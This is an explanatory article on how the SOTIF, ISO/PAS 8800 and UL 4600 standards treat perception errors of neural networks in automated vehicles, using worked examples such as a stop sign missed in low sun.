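# How SOTIF, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 treat insufficiencies of learned perception

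## What are SOTIF, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, and what counts as an insufficiency?

ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ANSI/UL 4600 are technical documents that vehicle developers use to argue that an automated vehicle is acceptably safe. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns the danger that remains when every component works as built. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without a human supervisor. All three apply to perception, the part of the system that turns camera, lidar and radar data into a description of the road. Developers build perception largely out of neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and these networks can be wrong even when nothing in them is broken.

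### A stop sign in low sun

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a junction where the town put up a stop sign last month. The car's map does not yet include the sign. The sun is low over the road ahead, and glare washes out the sign in the camera image. The camera works properly and the computer executes every instruction correctly, but the neural network does not detect the sign, and the car crosses the junction at 40 km/h.

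Engineers commonly divide such a system into sensing, planning and acting. Sensing produces an object list, which gives the class, position, size and speed of each thing detected around the car. The planner uses this list, the map and the traffic rules to choose a manoeuvre. Acting carries out the manoeuvre through the steering, brakes and motor. At this junction, the list might include a parked van 22 metres ahead and a cyclist moving away at 4 metres per second, but it includes no stop sign. Given that list, driving on is the correct choice.

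An object list is always a reconstruction of the scene. In its definitions, ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) describes the scene that a vehicle perceives as "an incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth". It adds that a complete and objective scene exists only in simulation.

### Fault or insufficiency

The ISO 26262 series, which carmakers have long used, covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. The malfunction can be random, such as a memory cell that flips, or systematic, such as a programming mistake repeated in every copy of the software. Both are deviations from the intended function, and ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended function is itself safe. The car at the junction did not deviate from its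 intended function, so it would still have crossed even if its developers had followed ISO 26262 fully.

ISO calls the cause in such a case a functional insufficiency, which can be either a performance insufficiency or an insufficiency of specification. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, here a network that loses signs in glare. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that leads to hazardous behaviour in some conditions even when the system meets it. For example, developers might list the signs that the network must report but leave out the hand-held stop sign of a school crossing guard. A network that ignores the hand-held sign then meets its specification, and the car drives into the crossing. ISO gives similar examples of an adaptive cruise control that follows too closely because its headway specification is incomplete, and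 a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody specified it. Either kind of insufficiency does harm only when a condition of the driving scenario, such as the low sun, activates it.

Under the definitions, a weakness counts as a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, or to a failure to prevent or handle misuse that the maker could reasonably have foreseen. Until analysis has established this, ISO calls the weakness a "potential" functional insufficiency. For example, if a detector mistakes a parked van for a parked lorry but the planner keeps the same distance from both, the error is not a functional insufficiency.

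The same detector can be sufficient in one vehicle and insufficient in another. Limited sensor range is one of ISO's examples of a performance insufficiency. A car that reacts after one second and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs *v* + *v*²/10 metres to stop from *v* metres per second. That is about 9 metres at 20 km/h and about 167 metres at 130 km/h. A camera that recognises obstacles at 80 metres is therefore ample for a shuttle driving at 20 km/h in a pedestrian zone but hazardous for a car driving at 130 km/h on a motorway.

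The operational design domain (ODD) settles the matter. It is the set of conditions in which the developer intends the system to work, such as the roads, weather and time of day. ISO also includes the vehicle's own speed and sensing capabilities. The developer of the car at the junction could exclude driving towards a low sun from the ODD, which would remove the hazard without any change to the network, provided the car can recognise when it is doing so.

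The boundary between ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 is less clear than the definitions suggest. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but it separates the two because their remedies differ. Learned components make the distinction harder to draw. If annotators mislabelled a thousand images of stop signs, the resulting blind spot would look like both a mistake in development, which is a systematic fault, and a limit of what the trained network can do, which is a performance insufficiency. No line of code would be defective. A table in ISO 21448 divides the causes of hazards among the standards, and it places functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms under ISO 21448.

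### Why "stop sign" has no complete specification

Some software has a complete specification, one that defines the correct output for every possible input. For example, a sorting routine is correct if its output contains exactly the items of its input, in ascending order, and a mathematician can prove that a given program satisfies this. Proving that a stop-sign detector is correct would need a specification that defines, for every possible image, whether it shows a stop sign that applies to this car.

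Traffic law does not supply that sentence, because it defines the physical sign, a red octagon with white letters, while the network receives only numbers. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 6.2 million of them, each typically between 0 and 255, and the rule would have to sort every such array into "stop sign" or "no stop sign". It would have to cover a sign half behind a branch, a sign under snow, a sign on a T-shirt, a reflection in a shop window, a sign being transported on a lorry, and a sign that faces the side street. People settle these cases by understanding the street, and nobody has managed to express that understanding in terms of pixels. "Pedestrian" is no easier to define. A requirement to detect pedestrians on the road leaves open whether a person on a scooter or a worker half inside a manhole counts, and from what distance and with how much of the body hidden.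 Position is easier to specify, because engineers can measure whether something stands 30 metres ahead and state a tolerance.

Safety engineers call this problem the semantic gap, meaning the difference between what society and the law expect of a vehicle, much of it unstated, and the technical requirements engineers can write. Machine learning is attractive for perception because labelled examples take the place of a specification that engineers cannot fully write. Developers collect images, people label them, and training adjusts the network until its outputs mostly match the labels.

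Let *g*(*x*) be the judgement that society would expect for an image *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be the network's output. The training data supply *g*(*x*) for perhaps a few million images, as accurately as the annotators could judge it. Testing can check whether *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) on a further finite sample. For every other image the car records, we can only infer from the sample that *f* and *g* agree, because nobody has a formula for *g* with which to prove it.

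ISO 21448 treats an incomplete specification as one of the insufficiencies that developers have to look for, and ISO notes that such a gap can be known or unknown at any point in the system's life. The standard also defines unreasonable risk in terms of society's expectations, as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", and an engineer cannot derive a pixel-level requirement from that definition.

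Lawmakers face the same difficulty. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which sets rules for automated valet parking, requires the vehicle to keep a safe distance from others based on the "smallest relevant object". The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The detector's capability therefore determines the requirement, the reverse of what one would expect. A separate clause does require the vehicle to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, without mentioning size.

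### What each document covers

ISO published ISO 21448 in June 2022, replacing a provisional version from 2019. It applies to functions that need a correct picture of the surroundings and derive it from complex sensors and algorithms. The 2022 edition extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, from level 1, where the system assists with steering or speed, to level 5, where it drives without a human under all conditions. The standard does not cover faults, cyberattacks or deliberate abuse. ISO sells the full text and publishes the introduction, scope and definitions as a free preview.

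ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that needs less consensus among ISO's members than an International Standard. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. Unlike ISO 21448, it also covers AI systems that don't need to perceive the road, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. The older standards still cover hazard and risk analysis of the whole vehicle.

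In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO states that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, to set detailed process or product requirements that would bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The document instead sets out principles by which each project builds its own "assurance argument", along with a life cycle that runs from requirements and data to operation on the road. It does not prescribe, for example, a detection rate for stop signs. ISO/TS 5083, which covers automated driving systems and applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them in an annex, was still in preparation when ISO/PAS 8800 came out.

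Underwriters Laboratories (2020), an American safety organisation, published the first edition of UL 4600 on 1 April 2020. The prefix ANSI marks it as an American National Standard. The third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), assumes a vehicle that operates without human supervision. It does not cover whether a driver stays alert or takes over in time, so a motorway assistant that relies on an attentive driver falls under ISO 21448 and only marginally under UL 4600.

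An assessment under UL 4600 examines a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes this as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. For the car at the junction, one claim might be that it stops at the stop signs in its ODD with a tolerably low miss rate. The argument would divide that claim into narrower ones about the detector, the map and the planner, each supported by test results. UL counts infrastructure, services and support processes as part of the system if safety depends on them, so the case would also cover the service that should have added the new sign to the map.

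A developer of driverless taxis can use these documents together: ISO 26262 for faults, ISO 21448 for insufficiencies of the vehicle and its elements, ISO/PAS 8800 for the trained detector, and UL 4600 for the safety case that gathers the results. This combination is optional. Underwriters Laboratories permits conformance with ISO 26262 and the 2019 version of ISO 21448 as part of UL 4600 but does not require it.

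Conformance with any of these documents proves less than a buyer might suppose. UL 4600 calls for both a self-assessment and an independent one, yet UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case and expects design teams to add to its checklists. In the ISO documents, the clauses that govern development begin with objectives and end with work products, which are the documents and results a team must be able to show. An assessor can check whether the team did the analysis and whether the results support its claims, but a team can pass that check and still have overlooked a hazard.

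### Status in late 2026

ISO is revising both of its documents. Work on a second edition of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN. ISO's project page for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* shows that the new edition reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The scope on that page repeats the 2022 wording, including the two forms of insufficiency. The 2022 text remains current until the new edition appears.

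ISO/PAS 8800 faces a larger change. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, as the life-cycle record for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) shows, and abandoned preliminary plans to split it into two further specifications of the same type. Instead, it registered two projects for full International Standards on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to contain definitions and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to contain general requirements for any AI technology, with details on machine learning left to later parts. The 2024 document refers to risk from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, while the scope of the new series refers only to "AI errors". Whether learned components keep the distinction between fault and insufficiency will depend on the vocabulary in Part 1, which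 has only been registered so far. A technical report with worked examples, listed as DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, has been under way since June 2026.

UL 4600 is the most settled of the three. Its third edition, from March 2023, added examples for autonomous trucks. The American National Standards Institute's web store still listed that edition as the latest in June 2026.

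Standards like these are voluntary, and the main rules on automated driving set their own legal tests. In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Article 3, which the European Commission amended in March 2026, requires vehicles to meet technical specifications in the regulation's annexes, as assessed by the approval authorities. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted worldwide rules on 24 June 2026, which the database GlobalAutoRegs lists as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the European Union, the United States, China, Japan and the United Kingdom among their supporters. It gives their expected start as within about a month, whereas The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026)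 gives January 2027. The rules require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system and show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, which is also the criterion in ISO 21448. A session report reproduced with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* records that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The ISO and UL documents can therefore help a manufacturer prepare the argument that regulators now expect, but the authorities still decide whether to approve the vehicle.

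## How does SOTIF trace hazardous driving back to a perception error?

An argument that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk has to connect errors inside the vehicle to injuries on the road. ISO 21448 does this with a chain of causes. A condition on the road activates a weakness in one part of the system, that part produces a wrong output, the vehicle behaves dangerously, and someone may get hurt. Developers follow the chain forwards to learn what harm a weak detector could cause, and backwards from a possible accident to learn what could lead to it.

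### The links of the chain

The chain of events leading to hazardous driving usually starts outside the vehicle, with a triggering condition. ISO defines this as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever caused the mistake, perhaps the sign standing straight ahead on a bend. Several conditions can also combine, or build up gradually, before the hazardous behaviour occurs.

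The triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency. If the insufficiency belongs to a single element, such as a camera, a detector or the planner, the immediate result is an output insufficiency. For a detector, this could be a pedestrian missing from the object list, a listed vehicle that does not exist, or a distance estimate 10 metres too long.

Whether the vehicle then behaves hazardously depends on its other elements. ISO calls a weakness in one element a single-point functional insufficiency if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and a multiple-point functional insufficiency if it does so only in combination with weaknesses in other elements. If a camera detector is the planner's only source of pedestrian detections, its tendency to miss pedestrians is a single-point insufficiency. If a lidar (a laser scanner) can also add pedestrians to the object list, both sensors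 have to miss a pedestrian for the planner to receive no detection. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) reproduces a passage of the standard that lets developers lower the validation targets for multiple-point insufficiencies, provided they consider whether the elements are independent. Low sun blinds a camera more than a lidar, but dense fog hampers both, so adding the lidar helps less in fog than its own miss rate would suggest.

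ISO defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level". Here, the hazardous behaviour is a failure to brake, and the hazard is the possible collision. Harm occurs only if a person is in the car's path and nobody averts the collision in time, but a car that fails to brake at an empty crossing still behaves hazardously. If a driver is supposed to supervise, ISO adds a second branch to the chain. In its example, a motorway assistant steers wrongly under one triggering condition, while a second triggering condition stops the cabin camera from detecting that the driver is inattentive. Harm requires both triggering conditions and the inattentive driver.

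The first link can involve both SOTIF (ISO 21448) and ISO 26262. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns a light sensor that loses sensitivity to ISO 26262, and dirt on a radar cover to ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside involves both standards, because the crack is a fault and the damp air is a triggering condition.

### Training data as part of the specification

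Engineers ordinarily fix an insufficiency of specification by writing the missing requirement, and a performance insufficiency by improving the component or restricting its use. With a learned detector, it is often hard to tell which of these two kinds of functional insufficiency is present.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) analyses a car that passes parked vehicles and cannot correctly predict what a pedestrian hidden behind one of them will do. The paper traces this to an insufficiency of specification, because the specification did not state that the ODD contains occluded areas where pedestrians may be present. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. One remedy is to specify occlusions and how the car should behave near them. The paper also derives a requirement that the training set contain labelled occluded areas.

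Researchers had described this double role of data before ISO 21448 appeared. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) observed that the standard assumes fully specified components, but a training set used in place of a specification is necessarily incomplete. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) called training data "a large indirect part of the design specification". The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concluded that a dataset should meet the quality requirements for any specification, including completeness, correctness and consistency.

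Suppose that a training set of two million images includes only 300 pedestrians in front of a low sun, and that the detector misses such people. If the dataset is part of the specification, this shortage is an insufficiency of specification. If the specification is instead the sentence "report pedestrians in daylight", the network has a performance insufficiency. A note in ISO's definitions settles some of these cases by classifying gaps in derived requirements as insufficiencies of specification, even if a company does not call those requirements its specification. A written data requirement that omits low sun is then an insufficiency of specification. If the requirement included low sun and the team met it, but the detector still fails, the detector has a performance insufficiency. Without a written data requirement, the classification is unclear, and a team that examines only the network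 may never audit the images.

### Four areas of scenarios and a loop of clauses

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether developers know them and whether they are hazardous. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists these as known and not hazardous (area 1), known and hazardous (area 2), unknown and hazardous (area 3), and unknown and not hazardous (area 4). Developers try to shrink area 3 by discovering its scenarios, which then fall into area 2, and to shrink area 2 by changing the system until those scenarios are no longer hazardous.

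Unknown scenarios include those nobody imagined and some whose conditions developers already know. Adee (2023) explains in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a doctoral thesis written with the supplier Bosch, that a scenario is also unknown if developers know the triggering condition but not how the system responds, or know two conditions separately but not their joint effect. For example, a team may have tested rain and low sun separately but not know how the system responds to low sun on a wet road.

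Clauses 5 to 13 of the standard organise the work. In the table below, the middle column follows the summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), and the right-hand column applies it to a car driving in a city.

| Clause | What developers do | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specify the function and design the system | State the roads, the speeds and the distance at which the detector must report pedestrians |
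| 6 | Identify and rate hazards, and set acceptance criteria | Set a maximum rate for failures to brake for a pedestrian |
| 7 | Search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions | Ask what could hide a pedestrian from the detector, and what the car would then do |
| 8 | Modify or restrict the function if the risk is too high | Add a sensor or lower the speed |
| 9 | Plan verification and validation | Choose the tests and their pass marks |
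| 10 | Evaluate known scenarios | Drive towards a dummy in low sun |
| 11 | Evaluate unknown scenarios | Drive long distances on public roads |
| 12 | Review the evidence and recommend for or against release | Check the results against the acceptance criteria |
| 13 | Observe the vehicles in operation | Investigate a near miss that a customer's car recorded |

In clause 6, developers set a behaviour aside if every hazard it causes is generally controllable or harmless. They search for the causes of every other behaviour in clause 7. If the system's response to a triggering condition is unacceptable, they modify the function under clause 8 and start again with the changed specification. They also return to clause 8 when tests fail or problems are found after release.

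Adee lists the kinds of modification that clause 8 suggests: improving or diversifying the sensors, improving the recognition algorithm, excluding certain conditions or times of day from the ODD, and handing control back to a driver. The last option is not available for a driverless taxi.

### How developers look for triggering conditions

A common technique is guide-word analysis, also called HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis). Analysts apply words such as "no", "more" and "less" to a description of the intended behaviour. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, apply them to a car that should brake for a stationary vehicle. "No" yields a braking interruption and "less" yields insufficient braking, both of which can lead to a rear-end collision. "More" yields unnecessarily hard braking, after which the car behind may hit the braking car. Applied to an object list, the same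 words yield deviations such as a missing pedestrian or too short a distance. The analysis lists deviations but not their causes. Analysts still have to think of the triggering conditions, such as low sun, and may miss some.

Other established methods look for causes, but Adee doubts that they suit an open road. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines one failure at a time, so it overlooks combinations. A cause tree works backwards from a hazardous event through its possible causes. It normally relies on the assumptions that each cause is either present or absent and that the basic causes are independent. Weather violates the independence assumption, because rain both dims the light and makes the road reflective.

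System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a diagram of control loops, showing controllers, the commands they issue and the feedback they receive. Analysts ask which commands would be dangerous if given wrongly, late or not at all, and then why the controller might make that error. In an example from ISO 21448 that Adee reproduces, a motorway pilot does not command braking before an imminent collision, because inadequate feedback about an obstacle's position or speed makes the road appear clear. The listed causes include a blocked or badly mounted sensor and a message delayed on a busy data bus. STPA is good at finding errors in the interaction between parts that each work correctly, but it gives no probabilities, and experts again have to supply the list of causes. Some causes, such as a delayed message, are closer to ISO 26262 faults than to limits of perception, so analysts have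 to separate the two afterwards.

The search depends less on what people remember if developers use an ontology of the road scene, which is a structured vocabulary of road users, road layouts, weather and visibility. They combine the entries that occur in their ODD. Eight kinds of lighting, six of weather and ten body postures already give 480 combinations to examine. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) turns triggering conditions such as occlusion, clutter or a narrow passage into simulator scenes, and counts a scene as a triggering condition if running it makes the system violate a safety constraint. Because the framework describes scenes by symbolic coordinates, it suits a pedestrian behind a van better than glare on a lens. An ontology also can't cover things missing from its vocabulary. Adee mentions e-scooters, which were not part of traffic a decade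 earlier, and Volvo's detection system for large animals, which could not handle how kangaroos move.

Adee's own method uses recorded data to find triggering conditions that experts left out. The experts first draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which, with a probability for each combination. In the case study of a lidar system that detects vehicles, factors such as occlusion, reflection and weather influenced the chance of a missed detection. The probabilities came from labelled recordings. A statistical test then picked out scenes that would be very rare if the Bayesian network were right, and experts tried to explain them. They attributed 29 scenes with missed detections to chance, but suspected new triggering conditions in a slightly larger number. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each. They suspected the labels eight times, so the search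 can also expose errors in the data used to evaluate the detector.

Adee then added candidate causes to the network and repeated the test. Adding traffic density as a cause of missed detections reduced the number of unexplained scenes by about 25%. Adding the activity of the other vehicle increased it by 29%, so the experts rejected that idea. Accounting for traffic density also changed earlier results. In one patch of road near the car, the estimated probability that the lidar would miss a heavily occluded vehicle rose from 0.79 to 0.95. If a team had set a limit of 0.8, only the original estimate would have met it.

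The method can test only factors for which labels exist, and it needs enough data on each. The recordings contained 199,645 data points from motorways but only 863 from urban roads, too few to establish whether road type matters. Adee also acknowledges that the final network may be incomplete.

### How many missed frames cause a crash?

Once developers know that glare causes missed detections, they need to know how many misses are acceptable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO 21448 for being vague about how to break a vehicle-level acceptance criterion down into performance figures for components, which the standard suggests doing for higher levels of automation. Czarnecki and Kuwajima offer a way to do this.

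The STEAM error model is based on the premise that a single missed frame rarely matters, because the detector may find the object a tenth of a second later and the car can brake slightly harder. STEAM therefore adds time to ISO's chain. It describes a dangerous output as a pattern of errors, such as the total time an obstacle is missing during an approach. It also separates conditions that affect the sensor input from conditions that affect whether bad behaviour causes harm. An obstacle ahead affects both, its colour affects only the camera image, and road friction affects only the outcome if the car relies on a camera. Triggering conditions must be ones that affect the sensor input.

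The companion method, MoSAFE, works backwards from the crash to calculate the dangerous patterns. Its inputs are the planner's braking rule, a model of the car's motion and the logic of the tracker, which links detections over time. In the main example, a car at 15 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres short, but it can brake at up to 8 m/s² if necessary. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate that a collision becomes possible if braking fails for more than 1.97 seconds in total, at the worst possible moments. Above 3.57 seconds, the impact can fall into the highest severity class.

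At ten frames per second, the approach lasts at most 150 frames, and in the model, no collision can occur if the obstacle is missing from the planner's object list in fewer than 19 of them. The analysis then moves back to the tracker, which keeps an object on the list through a few missed frames. The tracker can hide the detector's misses but never adds any, so keeping the detector below 19 misses is also safe, though somewhat stricter than necessary. The calculation stops at the neural network because nobody can trace its logic this way. Developers instead test how often the network produces the dangerous pattern.

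To check the method, Czarnecki and Kuwajima adjusted the model to a real driving system with a lidar detector and ran that system in a detailed simulator. The model predicted that up to 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe. In simulation, the car had no collisions in 100 runs with 23 missed frames, collided in 17% of runs with 24, and collided in every run with 27. The prediction was conservative mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could whenever the obstacle disappeared from the list. A hundred runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to about 3%, and the experiment covered only one scenario, a stationary vehicle straight ahead.

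The result shows why an average miss rate is a poor measure of safety. The simulated car needed at most 56 frames to stop, and 24 misses among them could cause a crash. If the detector missed each frame independently with a probability of 10%, that many misses would occur in about two of every ten billion approaches. But glare can last for the whole approach, so a detector with the same 10% miss rate might miss every frame on one approach in ten and none on the others. The car would then crash on one approach in ten.

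MoSAFE can miss dangers that its models leave out. The main example assumes exact measurements of distance and speed and ignores reaction delays, although the paper explains how to include them. The paper leaves steering errors to future work. The method also identifies which error patterns are dangerous but not what in the world causes them, so it complements the search for triggering conditions.

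### A pedestrian in low sun

In an example with invented figures, a city car detects pedestrians only with a camera. The car drives at 50 km/h and normally detects pedestrians at 60 metres. It takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs about 33 metres to stop.

Under clause 6, the team identifies late braking for a pedestrian as a hazardous behaviour. It can cause severe injury, and the pedestrian may have no time to jump aside, so the team has to look for causes. Under clause 7, an analyst applies the guide word "late" to the detector's output and pairs it with lighting conditions from the ontology. Test drives towards the evening sun then show that the detector does not report pedestrians until they are 25 metres away.

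The triggering condition is a low sun behind the pedestrian, which activates a performance insufficiency of the detector. The resulting output insufficiency is an object list that omits the pedestrian while they are between 60 and 25 metres away. The planner has nothing to brake for, so the car keeps its speed. Once the pedestrian appears on the list, the car travels almost 14 metres before the brakes act and hits them at about 33 km/h.

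Clause 8 allows several fixes. The team could add a lidar, which would turn a single-point insufficiency into a multiple-point one, or collect more images in low sun and retrain the network. The team decides to retrain, and until it has shown that the new network works, it limits the car to 36 km/h whenever a glare monitor detects the sun in the camera image. At that speed the car needs 20 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 5 metres.

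This changes the specification, so the analysis starts again at clause 5. The new glare monitor has its own insufficiencies, since sunlight reflected from a glass façade might blind the camera without triggering the monitor. Slowing down abruptly could also cause a rear-end collision, so the team specifies a gentle deceleration that begins before the glare becomes severe. If the modified car then stops for test dummies in low sun, the scenario moves from area 2 to area 1.

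### What Annex D.2 adds

A search that starts from hazardous driving may never reach the training process, where the lack of low-sun images arose. ISO 21448 addresses this in its Annex D. The contents list of ISO's 2021 draft includes a section D.2 of about six pages, titled "Implications for machine learning". The provisional version, ISO (2019), had a shorter annex on "off-line training", meaning training that developers complete before installing the network in a car.

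Torc, a developer of self-driving trucks, quotes some of the wording in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, a page about its own failure analysis for machine learning. According to Torc, ISO asks developers to identify potential functional insufficiencies in the "specification of machine learning" and the "measurement data for machine learning", and Annex D describes an analysis of the off-line training process. The team with the pedestrian detector could therefore also check how its data was collected, labeled and split. Its test drivers may have recorded mostly around midday. Its annotators may have skipped faint silhouettes against the sun, which would have taught the network to ignore them. Images from the same drive may be in both the training set and the test set, which would make the test results look better than they should.

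The annex is informative, which in ISO standards means it gives guidance but sets no requirements. A team can conform to ISO 21448 without following D.2 step by step, but it still has to find its system's functional insufficiencies.

### Can a list of triggering conditions be complete?

No method described here can show that it has found every triggering condition. Adee objects that ISO 21448 recommends several techniques without any argument that together they cover all such conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima go further and write that identifying triggering conditions "may neither be feasible nor necessary to assure safety". A network may miss a pedestrian because of the background or a pattern of noise that nobody can describe. To prove that one condition was the cause, developers would need a second image that differs only in that condition, which they can seldom get on a real street.

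Under one proposal, developers estimate the risk from perception errors without identifying their causes. They divide the ODD into classes of conditions and test how often the dangerous error pattern occurs in each. They then multiply that probability by how often the class occurs on the road, for example per kilometre, and add up the results.

That works only if the test data within each class resemble real driving. Suppose one class is "pedestrian, city, sunny", 2% of its encounters involve a low sun, and the detector dangerously misses 40% of the pedestrians in those encounters but only 0.2% in the rest. The true rate for the class is about 1%. A team that tests only around midday will measure 0.2% and underestimate the risk fivefold. With a list of known triggering conditions, even an incomplete one, the team would have known to test in the evening, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima recommend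 using such lists to choose classes and test data. Once engineers know the cause, they also know what to repair.

ISO addresses the objection in clause 11, which does not depend on a complete list of triggering conditions. Developers must show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria, for instance through long fleet tests, randomised inputs and a deliberate search for unusual cases. They add any new triggering condition they find to the analysis. This means showing statistically that the remaining unknown scenarios are rare enough, which may require an impractical amount of driving.

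## What does ISO/PAS 8800 demand of a learned component?

Under ISO 21448, developers trace a hazard back to an element such as a pedestrian detector. ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to explain why the trained network inside the detector makes errors and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It sets no detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk, so each project has to make that case in its own assurance argument.

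ISO makes only the introduction and contents list available for free. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives a detailed public account of the requirements. Hawkins is a safety researcher at the University of York and sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's. Many of the requirements he restates do not specify a threshold. Developers must justify their AI safety requirements as "reasonable", choose "sufficient" measures and write test cases that "adequately" verify the result. Developers decide what is sufficient and must defend that decision. An assessor can reject a weak justification, but the document sets no minimum detection rate for the network.

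ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle level, so the detector team takes its hazards from work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/TS 5083 (dated 2025 in the reference list of *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, 2025). The team could work through ISO/PAS 8800 without asking how a missed pedestrian leads to an injury, because the vehicle team should already have answered that.

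### Which components it covers

In ISO's vocabulary, an AI system contains one or more AI components, such as a trained network and the code that prepares its input. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the network falls under ISO/PAS 8800. Ordinary code that resizes the input images stays under ISO 26262, even though it belongs to the same AI system.

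A network may need AI safety requirements even if the hazard it causes gets the lowest rating under ISO 26262. That standard rates hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, and the lowest rating, QM, requires only ordinary quality management. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) consider an assistance function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the perception system mistakes a parallel road for the motorway, the car offers the function on a road that the function cannot handle. They rate this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, however, the same hazard needs a residual-risk assessment, because it could injure someone and the driver might not control it. They assume that the assessed risk is too high and derive AI safety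 requirements for the perception system.

### Where the errors come from

Clause 6 contains a causal model, which UL describes as a cause-and-effect chain for identifying the root causes of functional insufficiencies. A root cause in development leaves the network with an insufficiency. When certain inputs activate that insufficiency, the network produces an error that may violate a safety requirement. *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (Mickle and Nelson, 2025), a set of slides from a software vendor and a safety consultancy, lists three classes of root cause. The right-hand column below applies them to a detector that misses pedestrians in low sun.

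| Root cause | Clause | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 9 | Nobody required the network to detect people against a low sun |
| Design | 10 | The network shrinks the image until a distant silhouette covers only a few pixels |
| Data | 11 | The training images include few such people, or annotators skipped them |

The classes matter because their remedies differ. Another 50,000 evening images will not help much if the network reduces image resolution so much that every distant pedestrian becomes unrecognizable. According to Skoglund and colleagues, engineers respond to a failed test by assessing the risk, looking for the root cause, and then changing the requirements, the data, the model or the development process.

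With this classification, it also matters less whether training data are part of the specification, because developers can treat a shortage of low-sun images as a data problem whatever they call the dataset. But the classes only indicate which part of the development to examine. Engineers can check the requirements by reading them and the data by counting images, although they may have to retrain the network several times before they can attribute a miss to its design. Some misses will fit none of the explanations they try.

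### From a vehicle requirement to an AI safety requirement

The life cycle begins when the vehicle team gives the developers safety requirements for the AI system. The developers also need a definition of the input space, which has two parts in Hawkins's account. The semantic part describes what the sensors may encounter, such as roads, weather and objects, and follows from the ODD. The syntactic part describes the data themselves, such as image size and resolution. If the manufacturer switches to a new camera, the network may work less well because the images change, even on the same roads. Developers refine both parts as they discover which features affect the network.

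Developers then refine the vehicle team's requirements into AI safety requirements that they can build and test the network against. Each AI safety requirement must trace to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario, a triggering condition, a root cause of an insufficiency, or a factor that may influence the insufficiency. Developers must also justify that the refined requirements either achieve the original ones or prevent or mitigate the insufficiencies.

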